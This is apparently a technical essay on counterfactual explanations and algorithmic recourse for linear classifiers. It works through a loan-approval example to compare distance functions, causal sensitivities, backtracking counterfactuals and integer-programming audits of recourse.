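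Under each of these distances, the direction of the change depends only on the weights and the distance function. The case's score determines how far to move along that direction, and whether to move forwards or backwards. Two applicants whom the bank refuses under the same rule are therefore told to change the same features in the same proportions, but by different amounts. The person who writes an unconstrained counterfactual explanation of a linear classifier chooses only the distance function, because the model and the case determine the rest.

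Many other distance functions are possible, and *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) points out that each common choice expresses a preference about which counterfactuals to generate. If only the largest single change counts, every feature moves by the same amount, and the case (−1.5, 0) goes to (−1, 0.5). If only the number of changed features counts, changing x₁ alone and changing x₂ alone are equally good. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists several more distance functions, including the Gower distance, which can combine numbers with categories. It reports that the choice significantly affects the results.

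### Stopping short and going past

The direct formula moves the case exactly to the boundary, but Wachter and colleagues' search stops short because it penalises missing the target score without requiring the case to reach it. With a penalty of λ, a target of zero and the squared Euclidean distance, the search moves the case a fraction λ‖w‖²/(1 + λ‖w‖²) of the way to the boundary. For the weights (1, 2), λ = 1 moves it five-sixths of the way and leaves a score of −0.25, while λ = 100 leaves a score of −0.003.

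An explainer may also want to go past the boundary, because a small change can easily reverse the decision for a case that has barely crossed it. Salazar and colleagues work with support vector machines, which choose the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes, and they require a score of at least 1 on the favourable side. Replacing −s with 1 − s in the formulas changes the Euclidean counterfactual of (−1.5, 0) to (−1, 1). An error in the features can then reverse the new decision only if its length is at least 1/‖w‖, or about 0.45. However, the change needed to reach this counterfactual is longer, 1.12 instead of 0.67.

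### Units and scaling

The Euclidean distance and the sum of absolute changes are not much use when features have different units, because the counterfactuals they give depend on the units chosen. If the bank records savings in cents instead of dollars, the Euclidean counterfactual raises the loan applicant's salary by about 24,938 dollars and savings by 12.47 dollars. The counterfactual with the smallest sum of absolute changes switches from 5,000 dollars more in savings to 25,000 dollars more in salary. The Mahalanobis counterfactual stays the same because the covariance matrix changes along with the units.

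A simpler remedy is to divide each change by the feature's standard deviation. In the two-feature example, the standard deviations are 1.81 for x₁ and 0.39 for x₂. Raising x₁ by one standard deviation adds 1.81 to the score, while raising x₂ by one standard deviation adds 2 × 0.39, or about 0.77. Minimizing the absolute distance now changes only x₁, by 1.5, which is the same counterfactual as with the Mahalanobis distance.

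Standardising always favours the informative feature in this kind of two-feature problem. With the best weights, one standard deviation of noise in x₂ moves the score by |c| times as much as one standard deviation of noise in x₁, where c is the correlation between them, and |c| is less than 1. But standardising can fail with three features. Suppose two sensors each pick up a brain signal of −1 or 1 plus the heartbeat and a little noise of their own, and a third sensor picks up only the heartbeat, which has a variance of 1. The best weights are ½, ½ and −1. The first two readings each have a standard deviation of about 1.41, so changing either by that amount moves the score by about 0.71. Changing the third by one standard deviation moves the score by 1. The scaled absolute distance would therefore change only the heartbeat reading, which is unrelated to the signal, whereas the Mahalanobis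 distance would not change that reading.

Dividing each feature's change by its standard deviation before computing the Euclidean distance helps less. The counterfactual in the two-feature example becomes about (−0.23, 0.12), so most of the change is now in x₁. The suppressor still changes because this scaling doesn't account for how the features vary together.

Wachter and colleagues recommended dividing each absolute change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the records from the feature's median. A change of a given size then counts for less in a feature that varies a lot, and a few extreme records have little effect on the scale. They also wanted explanations to change only a few features so that they would be easier to communicate. For a linear classifier, minimizing their distance means changing only the feature with the largest product of weight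 and median absolute deviation, ignoring signs. In the two-feature example this is x₁, since the products are about 1.50 for x₁ and 0.52 for x₂.

They showed how much the distance matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score. For each student, they looked for the smallest change that would make the prediction exactly average, with race restricted to its two recorded codes. One student had a grade-point average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. The unscaled squared Euclidean distance lowered these to 1.5 and 38.4. Scaling by the standard deviation gave 3.0 and 34.0, and the recommended distance gave 3.1 and 34.0, so that only the exam score changed. The unscaled distance treats a whole grade point as no larger than a single exam mark, although grades have a much narrower range. It gave another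 student a grade-point average of −1.6. (The formula printed for the scaled version divides each squared change by the standard deviation instead of its square, so the units still have some influence.)

*Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) calls the recommended distance scale-free in the limited sense that multiplying one feature by a constant does not change the solution. It also shows that finding the counterfactual for a linear classifier is a linear programme, which standard software can solve exactly. The scaling remains common. For example, *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) uses it for numeric features and treats categories separately.

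The formula divides by zero if more than half of the records have the same value for a feature, as they might for past bankruptcies, because the median absolute deviation is then zero. The explanation can also switch from one feature to another when the records change. Suppose the median absolute deviation is 20,000 for salary and 4,100 for savings. Raising salary by its deviation adds 20,000 to the loan score, and raising savings by its deviation adds 20,500, so the method selects a 5,000 increase in savings. If newer records lower the deviation for savings to 3,900, raising savings by that amount adds only 19,500, and the method selects a 25,000 increase in salary instead, even though the bank's rule and the applicant have not changed.

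### Suppressors in counterfactual explanations

Wilming and colleagues used the Euclidean distance to show that counterfactual explanations change a suppressor's value. The best weights in their two-feature problem are proportional to (1, −k), where k is c·s₁/s₂, the noise correlation times the ratio of the noise's standard deviations. The boundary therefore consists of the points where x₁ = kx₂, which are the multiples of (k, 1). The nearest of these to a case (x₁, x₂) is its projection onto that line,

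(kx₁ + x₂)/(k² + 1) × (k, 1),

and reaching it changes the second feature by

k(x₁ − kx₂)/(k² + 1).

For a case that is not already on the boundary, this is zero only when k is zero. So the Euclidean counterfactual changes the suppressor whenever the noise in the two features is correlated, and changes it |k| times as much as the informative feature. In the numerical example, k is −2 and the projection of (−1.5, 0) is (−1.2, 0.6), as before. The formula printed in the paper gives (−0.3, 0.6), which scores 0.9 and so is not on the boundary. The paper's conclusion about the suppressor is still right.

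Wilming and colleagues warn that readers might wrongly infer that x₂ is correlated with the classifier's decision, or even has "a causal influence on the classifier decision". The second inference would be correct about the model, but it would be a mistake to infer that x₂ affects the real outcome. Haufe and colleagues put this more precisely, noting that counterfactual explanations may include suppressors whose manipulation has no effect on the real outcome.

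Their result also does not apply to all counterfactual explanations. In the same problem, a counterfactual computed with the Mahalanobis distance never changes the suppressor. Wilming and colleagues observe that the methods that assign zero importance to the suppressor all use the correlations in the data, rather than the model alone. Whether a counterfactual explanation uses those correlations depends on its distance function.

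### Whether "smallest" has a right meaning

Wachter and colleagues doubted that any one distance is correct in general. They noted that philosophers have long debated how to measure the distance between possible worlds without reaching a consensus, and they suggested that several different counterfactuals may be more informative than the single closest one. The bank could tell the loan applicant that either 25,000 more in salary or 5,000 more in savings would change the decision, and the applicant would not need to know which change the bank considers smaller.

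Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, approached the question through nine properties that one might want from a method of generating explanations. Three of them are that the method always returns something, that it mentions only values the case does not already have, and that substituting those values changes the decision. Amgoud and Cooper prove that a method has all three properties exactly when it ranks the possible changes, with every change that works above every one that fails, and returns those at the top. Any distance function gives such a ranking. The Euclidean, absolute and Mahalanobis distances therefore all pass, and the three properties give no reason to prefer one of them. (The proofs cover features with finitely many possible values, such as salaries in whole dollars up to some maximum.)

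A stricter kind of explanation gives new values that change the decision whatever the other features are. Savings of 30,001 get the loan applicant approved only because of the salary of 75,000, whereas savings of 45,001 would be enough even with no salary. This kind of explanation does not depend on a distance, but it may not exist. Suppose a lender approves only people who have both a job and a guarantor, which is the linear rule job + guarantor − 1.5 > 0, with each feature equal to 0 or 1. An applicant with a job but no guarantor would be approved after finding one, but only because of the job. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always return an explanation that contains only new values and meets this stricter requirement.

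Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, avoid this problem with explanations that specify which features change, their new values, and which other features must keep their present values. Any remaining features can take any value. The lender's explanation would be "find a guarantor and keep the job". The definition requires that no smaller set of changed features could alter the decision, and it uses no distance function.

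The definition can allow more than one explanation for the same case. In the paper's worked example, three features are each 0 or 1, and the answer is yes if x₃ is 1 or if x₁ and x₂ are both 1. This is also a linear classifier, with the score x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − 1.5. For the case (1, 0, 0), one valid explanation changes x₂ and keeps x₁ fixed, and another changes x₃ and lets the other two vary freely. The algorithm tries to remove features from the set of changes one at a time, so the order in which it tests them determines which explanation it finds.

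When numeric features have no limits, the definition narrows the choice of features even less. A large enough change to any feature with a non-zero weight will flip a linear classifier, so x₁ alone and the suppressor x₂ alone both qualify in the two-feature example. The definition also does not specify how large the change should be. Ignatiev and colleagues offer an optional step that improves the new values, for example by moving them further from the boundary or by making the change smaller. Making the change smaller requires a distance function again.

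Their experiments also give a practical reason to avoid the word "closest". They explained 3,755 predictions on 21 datasets. For models made of many decision trees, they tried to list every counterfactual that changed the fewest features. The search reached its five-minute limit in 428 cases. Where it finished, the median number of equally close answers was 19 and the largest was 17,697. They also ran an implementation of Wachter and colleagues' method on the same tree models. It minimised a sum of scaled absolute changes, but the counterfactuals it found still changed a median of 16 features. For a linear classifier, the exact minimum of such a sum changes one feature if there are no ties or limits, but a numerical search on a more complicated model may not find a solution that changes few features.

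People's judgments don't clearly favour small changes either. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 participants to rate 85 counterfactual explanations about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for qualities such as plausibility and clarity. They compared the ratings with seven standard measures, including the number of changed features and the sum of absolute changes. The correlations were generally weak and differed between datasets, and combining the measures did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships, so it does not rule out a modest preference for small changes. All the explanations came from one method, which already looked for nearby and plausible cases.

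A distance can still be right for a particular purpose. Wachter and colleagues justified the absolute distance partly as a way to check a person's data for mistakes. They assumed that errors in different entries are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and allows occasional large errors. Under that assumption, the smallest weighted sum of absolute changes is the most probable set of errors that would bring the true score to the boundary. But each change should then be divided by the typical size of an error in that entry, whereas the median absolute deviation measures how much people differ from one another. Salaries can vary by tens of thousands of dollars between applicants even if the bank almost always records them correctly.

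The Mahalanobis distance is a better choice for showing how cases near the boundary typically differ from this one. An applicant who wants to know the easiest way to get the loan needs a distance based on effort, which neither the spread of the data nor the size of recording errors measures.

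## Changing the model's input versus changing the world

When applicants change their actual salary or savings, a change in one may cause a change in the other. A counterfactual explanation ignores this because it compares two completed application forms, and any number on a form can change without affecting the rest. The explanation can therefore describe the classifier exactly but still be badly wrong about what would happen to the applicant.

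### Why a counterfactual explanation is a causal claim about the model

The argument for reading a counterfactual explanation as an interventional statement has three premises.

1. The classifier is a fixed function, so its inputs alone determine its score.
2. Entering a new value for one input and leaving the others as they are is an intervention on that input in Pearl's sense.
3. The function has no random element, so the same inputs always produce the same score.

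Premises 1 and 2 imply that "with savings of 30,001, this application would succeed" is a true interventional statement about the bank's rule. Premise 3 implies that it is also true of this particular application, because the rule has no background factors of its own.

The premises don't describe how people come to have their salaries and savings, so any conclusion about that requires a causal model of the features.

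In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020) explicitly separate changing the input from changing the world by giving each feature two variables. One is the true feature of the person or object, and the other is the number that enters the algorithm. Normally the true feature determines the input and the two are equal. An intervention on the input breaks that link, as when a clerk types 31,000 for an applicant who has 25,000. Nothing about the applicant changes, so the effect on the output doesn't depend on how the applicant's true features affect one another. Janzing and colleagues write that "the only causal knowledge needed" is that the inputs cause the output.

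Janzing and colleagues applied this argument to a dispute about Shapley values. Calculating a Shapley value involves removing features from a case, which in practice means averaging the model's output over other values those features might have had. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two features are always equal in the data, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the case (1, 1), the output is ½ above its average. One method replaces a removed feature only with values that occur together with the remaining feature's value. This gives x₂ half of the credit, because knowing x₂ is enough to know x₁. The other method draws values from the whole population, which gives x₂ no credit. Janzing and colleagues defend the second method because it matches what happens when someone sets the inputs.

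### Whether "associational" is the right label

A recent survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), appears to contradict this view. It reviews methods that divide a prediction among the features, and states that most of them, including all those based on gradients, "compute associational quantities" and become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. The survey leaves out linear models and counterfactual explanations, but its claim would apply to weights too, because the gradient of a linear classifier's score is its list of weights.

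This is mistaken as a claim about the model. Sarpong and Commey define a causal feature effect as the change in the prediction under an external intervention on a feature. If someone intervenes on the input, the weight is exactly that effect, whatever process produced the data. Elsewhere in the survey, they say that replacing absent features with reference values corresponds to a hard intervention, which fixes a variable outright. Janzing and colleagues say that their approach can remain agnostic about the causal relations between the true features. This contradicts Sarpong and Commey's report that the approach requires the user to specify the correct causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects.

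*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained neural network as a structural causal model in which each layer's values are the effects of the previous layer's. Under this description, a gradient estimates an input's causal influence on the output. It is only an estimate because a network can respond differently to large and small changes, but it is exact for a linear classifier's score.

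Sarpong and Commey are right, however, to warn against concluding from an attribution that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon, and Janzing and colleagues don't contradict this. Sarpong and Commey also warn against claiming that one more unit of a feature would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. That claim can fail on arithmetic alone. If applicants earn 100,000 on average, the Shapley value of this applicant's salary, calculated in Janzing and colleagues' way, is 1 × (75,000 − 100,000) = −25,000, but one more dollar of salary adds 1 to the score.

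The dispute comes partly from using one word for two distinctions. Freiesleben, in a doctoral thesis on explainable AI, points out that an explanation can be associative or causal, and can be about either the model or the phenomenon being modelled. A counterfactual explanation of the bank's decision is causal and about the model, while the observation that people with more savings tend to repay is associative and about the phenomenon. "Interventional" is ambiguous in the same way. Janzing and colleagues intervene on the model's inputs and need no causal graph, whereas the interventional Shapley values that Martin and Haufe propose for scientific discovery require knowledge of how the features arose.

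A different objection is that input interventions can create cases that would never occur. Sarpong and Commey regard a model's behaviour on such cases as extrapolation. They describe an attack in which a model discriminates on realistic cases but not on the artificial ones that an explanation method uses. This attack cannot work with a linear classifier, because the same weights apply to every input. Its score for an impossible application may be a poor prediction of repayment, but the explanation of the score is still correct.

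### Direct and total sensitivity

Karimi and colleagues use their loan example to show how much the causal relations between features can matter. They suppose that people save 30% of their salary, so that

savings = 0.3 × salary + u,

where u stands for the background factors that affect savings. For the applicant with a salary of 75,000 and savings of 25,000, u is 2,500. A raise of 10,000 increases savings to 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000, and the score becomes

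85,000 + 5 × 28,000 − 225,000 = 0.

The raise of 10,000 therefore takes the applicant to the boundary. A counterfactual explanation that changes only salary asks for 25,000. (The equation leaves out time. The extra 3,000 would take about a year to build up, so the applicant should not reapply on the day of the raise.)

A feature's direct sensitivity is how much the score changes per unit of an input intervention on that feature, which for a linear classifier is the feature's weight. Its total sensitivity is how much the score changes per unit of a real-world intervention, including the effect of any changes this causes in other features. For the applicant, the direct sensitivities are 1 for salary and 5 for savings. An extra dollar of salary adds 1 to the score directly and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 through savings, so the total sensitivities are 2.5 for salary and 5 for savings.

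The same calculation works for any number of features if the causal relations are linear. Write

x = Bx + u,

where the entry of B in row i and column j is the direct effect of one unit of feature j on feature i, and u contains the background factors. Assume that no feature affects itself through a chain of others. Solving for the features gives x = (I − B)⁻¹u, where I is the identity matrix. If an action adds d to the right-hand side, the features change by (I − B)⁻¹d and the score changes by w·(I − B)⁻¹d. The total sensitivities are therefore

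t = ((I − B)⁻¹)ᵀw.

The inverse equals I + B + B² + …, where B contains the direct effects, B² the effects that pass through one other feature, and so on. Equivalently, t = w + Bᵀt, so a feature's total sensitivity is its weight plus, for each feature it directly affects, the size of the effect multiplied by the affected feature's total sensitivity.

Total and direct sensitivities can have opposite signs. Karimi and colleagues describe a team choosing a site for a rice paddy, where each 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by about 1°C. Suppose a linear model of the yield adds 2 points for every 100 metres of altitude and 3 for every degree of temperature. The direct sensitivity to 100 metres of altitude is 2, but the total sensitivity is 2 − 3 = −1. A counterfactual explanation could recommend a higher site even though moving there would lower the score.

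Even together, the weights and the data do not determine the total sensitivities. In the population that Karimi and colleagues simulated, salary affects savings. Salary has a variance of 10⁹ and the background factor in savings has a variance of 6.25 × 10⁶, so the correlation between salary and savings is about 0.97. The same variances and correlation could arise if savings affected salary, perhaps by paying for training, with each extra dollar of savings raising salary by about 3.12. They could also arise if family background affected both and neither affected the other. If the data are normally distributed, no number of records is enough to distinguish these three possibilities, but they have different consequences for the applicant.

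| Causal relation | Total sensitivity to salary | Total sensitivity to savings | Raise needed | Extra savings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary affects savings | 2.5 | 5 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Savings affect salary | 1 | 8.12 | 25,000 | 3,080 |
| Family background affects both | 1 | 5 | 25,000 | 5,000 |

All of these figures concern the bank's decision. Whether a raise would make the applicant more likely to repay is a separate question.

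### Acting on a counterfactual explanation

Someone who acts on a counterfactual explanation may not end up with the feature values it describes. One such explanation describes the applicant with a salary of 100,000 and unchanged savings of 25,000. If the applicant gets that salary and still saves 30% of it, savings rise to 32,500 and the score rises to 37,500, well past the decision boundary. The applicant would have to give up 7,500 of those savings to match the explanation exactly.

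Karimi and colleagues state that acting only on the features that a counterfactual explanation changes leads, in general, to the case it describes if and only if those features have no descendants. Descendants are other features that they affect, directly or through intermediate steps. Descendants that the person also sets directly don't matter, because their values no longer depend on their causes. Increasing savings by 5,000 meets the condition if savings affect no other feature. If no feature affects any other, every counterfactual explanation meets it.

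An applicant who doesn't end up matching the case described in the counterfactual may still get the loan. The result depends on whether the effects on other features help or hurt. The applicant with the 25,000 raise is approved but has worked harder than necessary, while the rice growers get a worse result than before.

When people act on several features at once, the result also depends on whether they fix a feature at a value or add to it while its usual causes continue to operate, a distinction drawn by Karimi and colleagues. For example, the applicant might get a raise of 5,000 and a gift of 2,500 from family. If the applicant keeps saving 30% of salary, savings rise by 4,000 and the score reaches zero. If the applicant instead fixes savings at 27,500 and spends the rest, the score reaches only −7,500. Total sensitivities can be summed for actions that add to features, but not always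 for actions that fix them.

Karimi and colleagues propose searching over actions instead of altered cases. For each possible action, their method uses the causal model to predict all the person's features afterwards, and it picks the smallest action that changes the decision. They tested this on German credit records with four features: gender, age, the amount of credit and the repayment period. They measured an action's size by dividing each change by the feature's range and adding up the results.

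One applicant, a 32-year-old man, wanted to borrow 1,938 over 24 months. The counterfactual recommendation was to wait six years. The causal recommendation was to wait one year and borrow 800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the researchers' measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 people rejected by a logistic regression, the counterfactual recommendations required on average 39% more effort than the causal ones, with a reported spread of ±24%. For a decision tree, the difference was 65% ± 8%.

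These percentages depend on a causal model whose graph Karimi and colleagues assumed and whose equations they fitted by linear regression. They used the same equations to choose the actions and to predict that the actions would work, and no real applicants tested the predictions by reapplying a year later. The direction of the result is also unsurprising, since they prove that their lowest-cost action never has a higher cost than a counterfactual-based action that is feasible and succeeds. Their cost measure also assigns zero cost to holding a feature at its present value, although they note that doing so can take effort.

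### Backtracking counterfactuals

Another way to take account of causal relations is to leave them all intact and ask how the background conditions would have had to differ. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) illustrates this with a standard example in which a court orders an execution, a captain signals, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. What would have happened if the first rifleman had not shot?

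On the interventional reading, the rifleman who does not shoot breaks the usual pattern, and everything before his decision stays the same. The court still gives the order, the other rifleman still shoots and the prisoner still dies. On the backtracking reading, he would have shot if the captain had signalled, so there was no signal and no court order, and the prisoner lives. von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined event, but mostly did not backtrack when asked directly about its effects.

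Suppose we ask what the applicant would have been like with savings of 30,000. If someone gives the applicant 5,000, their salary stays at 75,000. Backtracking instead allows any combination of a higher salary and a larger background factor in savings that produces 30,000, so it needs a distance function to choose between them. A distance based on the covariance of the background factors treats a change as small if the factor varies a lot. With the variances from Karimi and colleagues' simulation, the closest combination has a salary of about 90,584 and only 325 more in the background factor. People with higher savings mostly have higher salaries in this population, so a higher salary is the likeliest explanation of the extra savings, even though giving the applicant 5,000 would not raise their salary.

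We can apply the same distance to the loan decision. Let A = (I − B)⁻¹, so that x = Au, and let Ω be the covariance matrix of the background factors. If the factors change by ε, the features change by δ = Aε. The squared distance is then

εᵀΩ⁻¹ε = δᵀ(AΩAᵀ)⁻¹δ = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ,

because the covariance matrix of the features, Σ, is AΩAᵀ. The right-hand side is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the original and altered features. The closest backtracking counterfactual therefore moves the features in the direction Σw, like the Mahalanobis counterfactual, and the bank can compute it from the weights and the records without knowing the causal graph.

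For the applicant, Σw is (2.5 × 10⁹, 7.81 × 10⁸), and reaching the boundary takes about 9,756 more in salary and 3,049 more in savings. If salary affects savings, the raise accounts for 2,927 of the extra savings, and a change in the background factor accounts for the other 122. If savings affect salary, or family background affects both, the background changes differ, but the changes in salary and savings are the same.

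A backtracking counterfactual can be poor advice. A raise of 9,756 brings the applicant nearly to the boundary if salary affects savings, but leaves the score at about −15,244 if savings affect salary. Backtracking gives the same answer in both cases because it describes the circumstances in which an otherwise similar applicant would have been approved, not the effect of any action. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) likewise notes that changing a background factor is not an intervention. von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend backtracking for understanding, diagnosing or contesting a decision, but accept that advice on what to do requires interventions.

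They also say that Wachter and colleagues' explanations neither backtrack nor intervene, because the explanations hold the other features fixed even if changing one feature would change them. That is correct if the variables are the applicant's real salary and savings. But if the variables are the numbers in the form, the explanations do intervene, because changing one number doesn't change the others.

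The causal graph has no effect on the answer only because the model is linear and the distance uses the actual covariance of the background factors. If we instead count a one-dollar change in any background factor as equally large, the answer is $2,000 more in salary and $4,600 more in savings when salary affects savings, but about $9,830 more in salary and $3,034 more in savings when savings affect salary.

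The causal graph also matters when relations are non-linear. In *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to represent the causal equations behind images of handwritten digits, in which thicker strokes caused higher intensity. Their algorithm repeatedly replaces the equations with a linear approximation and solves the resulting problem exactly. With the correct graph, asking for a thicker digit did not change intensity's own background factor. When they reversed the arrow between thickness and intensity and retrained the model, the same request changed that factor by an amount that depended on the distance function.

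Backtracking may also change more than the reader of an explanation wants. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) points out that it can alter variables unrelated to bringing about the imagined difference. In the loan example, if salary and rent vary together, an applicant's rent would change along with their salary, even if rent had zero weight in the classifier.

Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025), in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, combine the two kinds of distance. They minimise the distance between the original and altered features plus λ times the distance between the original and altered background factors. Setting λ to zero gives an ordinary counterfactual explanation, and as λ grows the result approaches a backtracking one. Suppose both distances are squared, with Euclidean distance for the features and the covariance-based distance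 for the background factors. Raising λ then moves the applicant's answer from 962 in salary and 4,808 in savings towards 9,756 and 3,049.

Fatemi and colleagues also prove that, if one can recover the background factors from the features, some backtracking change always reproduces the interventional counterfactual. For savings of 30,000, that change adds 5,000 to the background factor in savings and leaves salary alone. But this permitted change need not be the closest one, as the salary of 90,584 shows. So the theorem does not show that the method's usual answer predicts the effect of an action, even though Fatemi and colleagues describe their explanations as actionable. One advantage they claim over causal recourse is speed, because a search for the best intervention may have to consider every subset of the features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets.

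### Recourse when the causal model is uncertain

A bank usually doesn't know the causal equations that connect its applicants' features, and may not even know the graph. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) agree that this is a problem for causal recourse. They prove that if an action affects other features, it is in general impossible to guarantee a favourable decision without knowing the true equations, however much data one has, even from randomised experiments.

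The reason is that experiments measure how a group responds on average, while a guarantee concerns an individual. Suppose an experiment shows that people save 30% of a raise on average. Everyone might save 30%, or half might save 60% and the other half nothing. In the second case, an applicant who saves 60% needs a raise of 6,250, because each dollar adds 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4 to the score, while an applicant who saves nothing needs 25,000. A raise of 10,000 would bring the saver's score to 15,000 and the other applicant's to −15,000.

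In this example, the experiment might still reveal the two groups by showing how widely savings vary after the raise. The proof uses two causal models that no experiment can distinguish. In both, a background factor U takes each whole number from 0 to K with equal probability. Under some conditions, one model sets a feature to U and the other sets it to K − U. Since K − U is also equally likely to be any of these numbers, the two models predict the same results for any population. But for a person whose U is 0, the first model predicts a value of 0 and the second predicts K.

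Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore look for actions that will probably succeed. One of their methods assumes that each feature is an unknown function of its causes plus normally distributed noise. It averages over the functions that fit the data, which gives a range of predictions for what would happen to the individual. It then searches for the action that requires the least effort while keeping the classifier's expected output above the threshold by a margin that grows with the uncertainty of the predictions.

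In a simplified version of the loan example, this caution increases the raise the applicant needs. Suppose the bank estimates that the applicant would save 30% of a raise, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each dollar of salary then adds 2.5 to the score on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A raise of 10,000 reaches the boundary if the estimate is exactly right. To reach it even if the saving rate is one standard deviation lower, the applicant needs a raise of 12,500, and for two standard deviations, about 16,667.

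Their other method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It predicts the average result of an action among people who resemble the applicant in the features that the action cannot affect. This prediction is less personal, so an action that works on average for similar people may fail for this applicant. In their experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic loan data, methods that relied on a single estimate of the equations often recommended actions that failed or required larger changes than necessary. The group-based method worked better when the noise assumption was false.

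Both methods still require the causal graph and assume that no hidden factor affects more than one feature. They therefore account for uncertainty about how much a raise increases savings, but not about whether salary affects savings or savings affect salary. A bank that is unsure of the direction could compare the recommendations under each graph, as in the table above, and check which actions work under all of them.

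The bank can sometimes advise an applicant without estimating how much of a raise they would save. As long as higher pay does not reduce the applicant's savings, any raise above 25,000 secures the loan, because the raise alone increases the score enough and any extra savings can only help. A smaller raise might also be enough.

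## Which changes count as valid

The formulas for the smallest change can produce impossible results, such as a loan applicant becoming five years younger. People who write counterfactual explanations therefore restrict the changes they consider. A valid change is one that meets these restrictions, though some researchers instead call a change valid if it flips the decision. The restrictions may require that the altered case is a possible input, that a person could bring the change about, that the altered case resembles real ones, or that the change respects the causal relations between features. Each restriction changes the question being asked and can change the answer for a linear classifier.

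### Inputs that could exist

When features are whole numbers, the smallest valid change usually overshoots the decision boundary. Suppose each credit card lowers the score by 8 and an applicant's score is −20. The formula gives a change of 2.5 cards, but an applicant can only close a whole number of them. Closing two leaves the score at −4, so the smallest valid change is to close three, which raises it to 4.

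Categories need more care. A model usually stores a category such as housing as several features, exactly one of which is 1 while the others are 0, an arrangement known as one-hot encoding. Suppose the weights are 3 for owning a home, 1 for renting and 0 for anything else. A tenant who becomes an owner changes two entries at once and gains 3 − 1 = 2 points. An unconstrained search could set "own" to 1, leave "rent" at 1 and gain 3 points for an applicant who both owns and rents the same home. Salazar and colleagues prevent this by requiring the entries for each category to add up to 1. (Each entry must also be 0 or 1, since 2 and −1 add up to 1 as well.)

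This restriction also makes the explanation less arbitrary. Adding 10 to all three housing weights and subtracting 10 from the constant leaves the score of every properly completed form unchanged. With these new weights, an unconstrained search might pick housing as the easiest thing to change, but a search over properly completed forms gives the same answer as before. That answer is a form the classifier would approve, though the applicant may not be able to submit it truthfully.

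### Freezing some of the features

Suppose some features may not change at all, and write w_A for the weights of the features that may. The frozen features add nothing to the change in score, so the case reaches the boundary when w_A·δ_A = −s, where s is its present score. The smallest Euclidean change is

δ_A = −s w_A / ‖w_A‖².

When some features are frozen, the case moves only along the remaining weights, w_A. The length of the change is |s|/‖w_A‖, which is never shorter than the unconstrained |s|/‖w‖. In the two-feature example with weights (1, 2), freezing x₂ sends the case (−1.5, 0) to (0, 0) instead of (−1.2, 0.6), and the length rises from 0.67 to 1.5. If x₁ is frozen instead, only the suppressor variable x₂ can change. It then rises by 0.75 under every distance function, including the Mahalanobis distance, which leaves x₂ unchanged when both features can change.

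A large enough change to any remaining feature with a non-zero weight still reaches the boundary, but limits on how much each feature can change can prevent this. Suppose the loan applicant can get a raise of at most 15,000 and add at most 1,500 to savings. The score can then rise by at most 15,000 + 5 × 1,500 = 22,500. The applicant needs 25,000, so no valid change exists.

### Proving that no valid change exists

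When features are whole numbers or categories, or have limits, no simple formula gives the smallest change, but a computer can still find it exactly. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) expresses the problem as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each permitted value of each changeable feature has a variable that is 1 if the value is selected and 0 if not. A solver searches for the selection with the lowest total cost that has one value per feature and raises the score by at least −s.

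In their experiments, a standard solver took less than a tenth of a second per person to find the smallest change that would turn a refusal into an approval, or to prove that the person has no recourse, meaning that no such change exists. A step-by-step search, like that of Wachter and colleagues, cannot prove this because it may have missed a change that works.

Ustun and colleagues used the program to audit logistic regressions on three lending datasets. They measured the difficulty of a change by the largest shift in any feature's percentile, which assumes that a shift of one percentile is equally hard in every feature. On the records of 30,000 credit card customers, they varied the penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights. This barely affected the error rate. Everyone had recourse under weak penalties, but fewer people did as the penalty grew, because it removed changeable features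 from the model. The median person who still had recourse then had to shift some feature by at least 39 percentiles, up from 20.

Repeating the audit with different features held fixed showed that some customers had no recourse because of a feature that records whether a customer has ever defaulted. Replacing it with one that records only recent defaults would give these customers recourse.

On the second dataset, of 150,000 borrowers, Ustun and colleagues trained one model without people under 35 and another on all ages. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.66 under the first model and 0.14 under the second. On the third dataset, of 1,000 German borrowers, the cost could differ between men and women with similar predicted risk, although the model did not use sex as a feature.

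Such audits can go wrong if they leave out constraints that link features. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, handle these constraints by listing every combination of values a person could reach and running the model on each. They tested logistic regression on 5,842 applications for home-equity credit and found that 22.2% of the refused applicants had no recourse. When they enforced only simple rules, such as requiring certain features to be whole numbers or only to increase, about 99% of the refused applicants appeared to have recourse. Ustun and colleagues' program can include certain linked constraints, but the version in this test handled each feature separately and gave 41.1% of refused applicants an impossible change.

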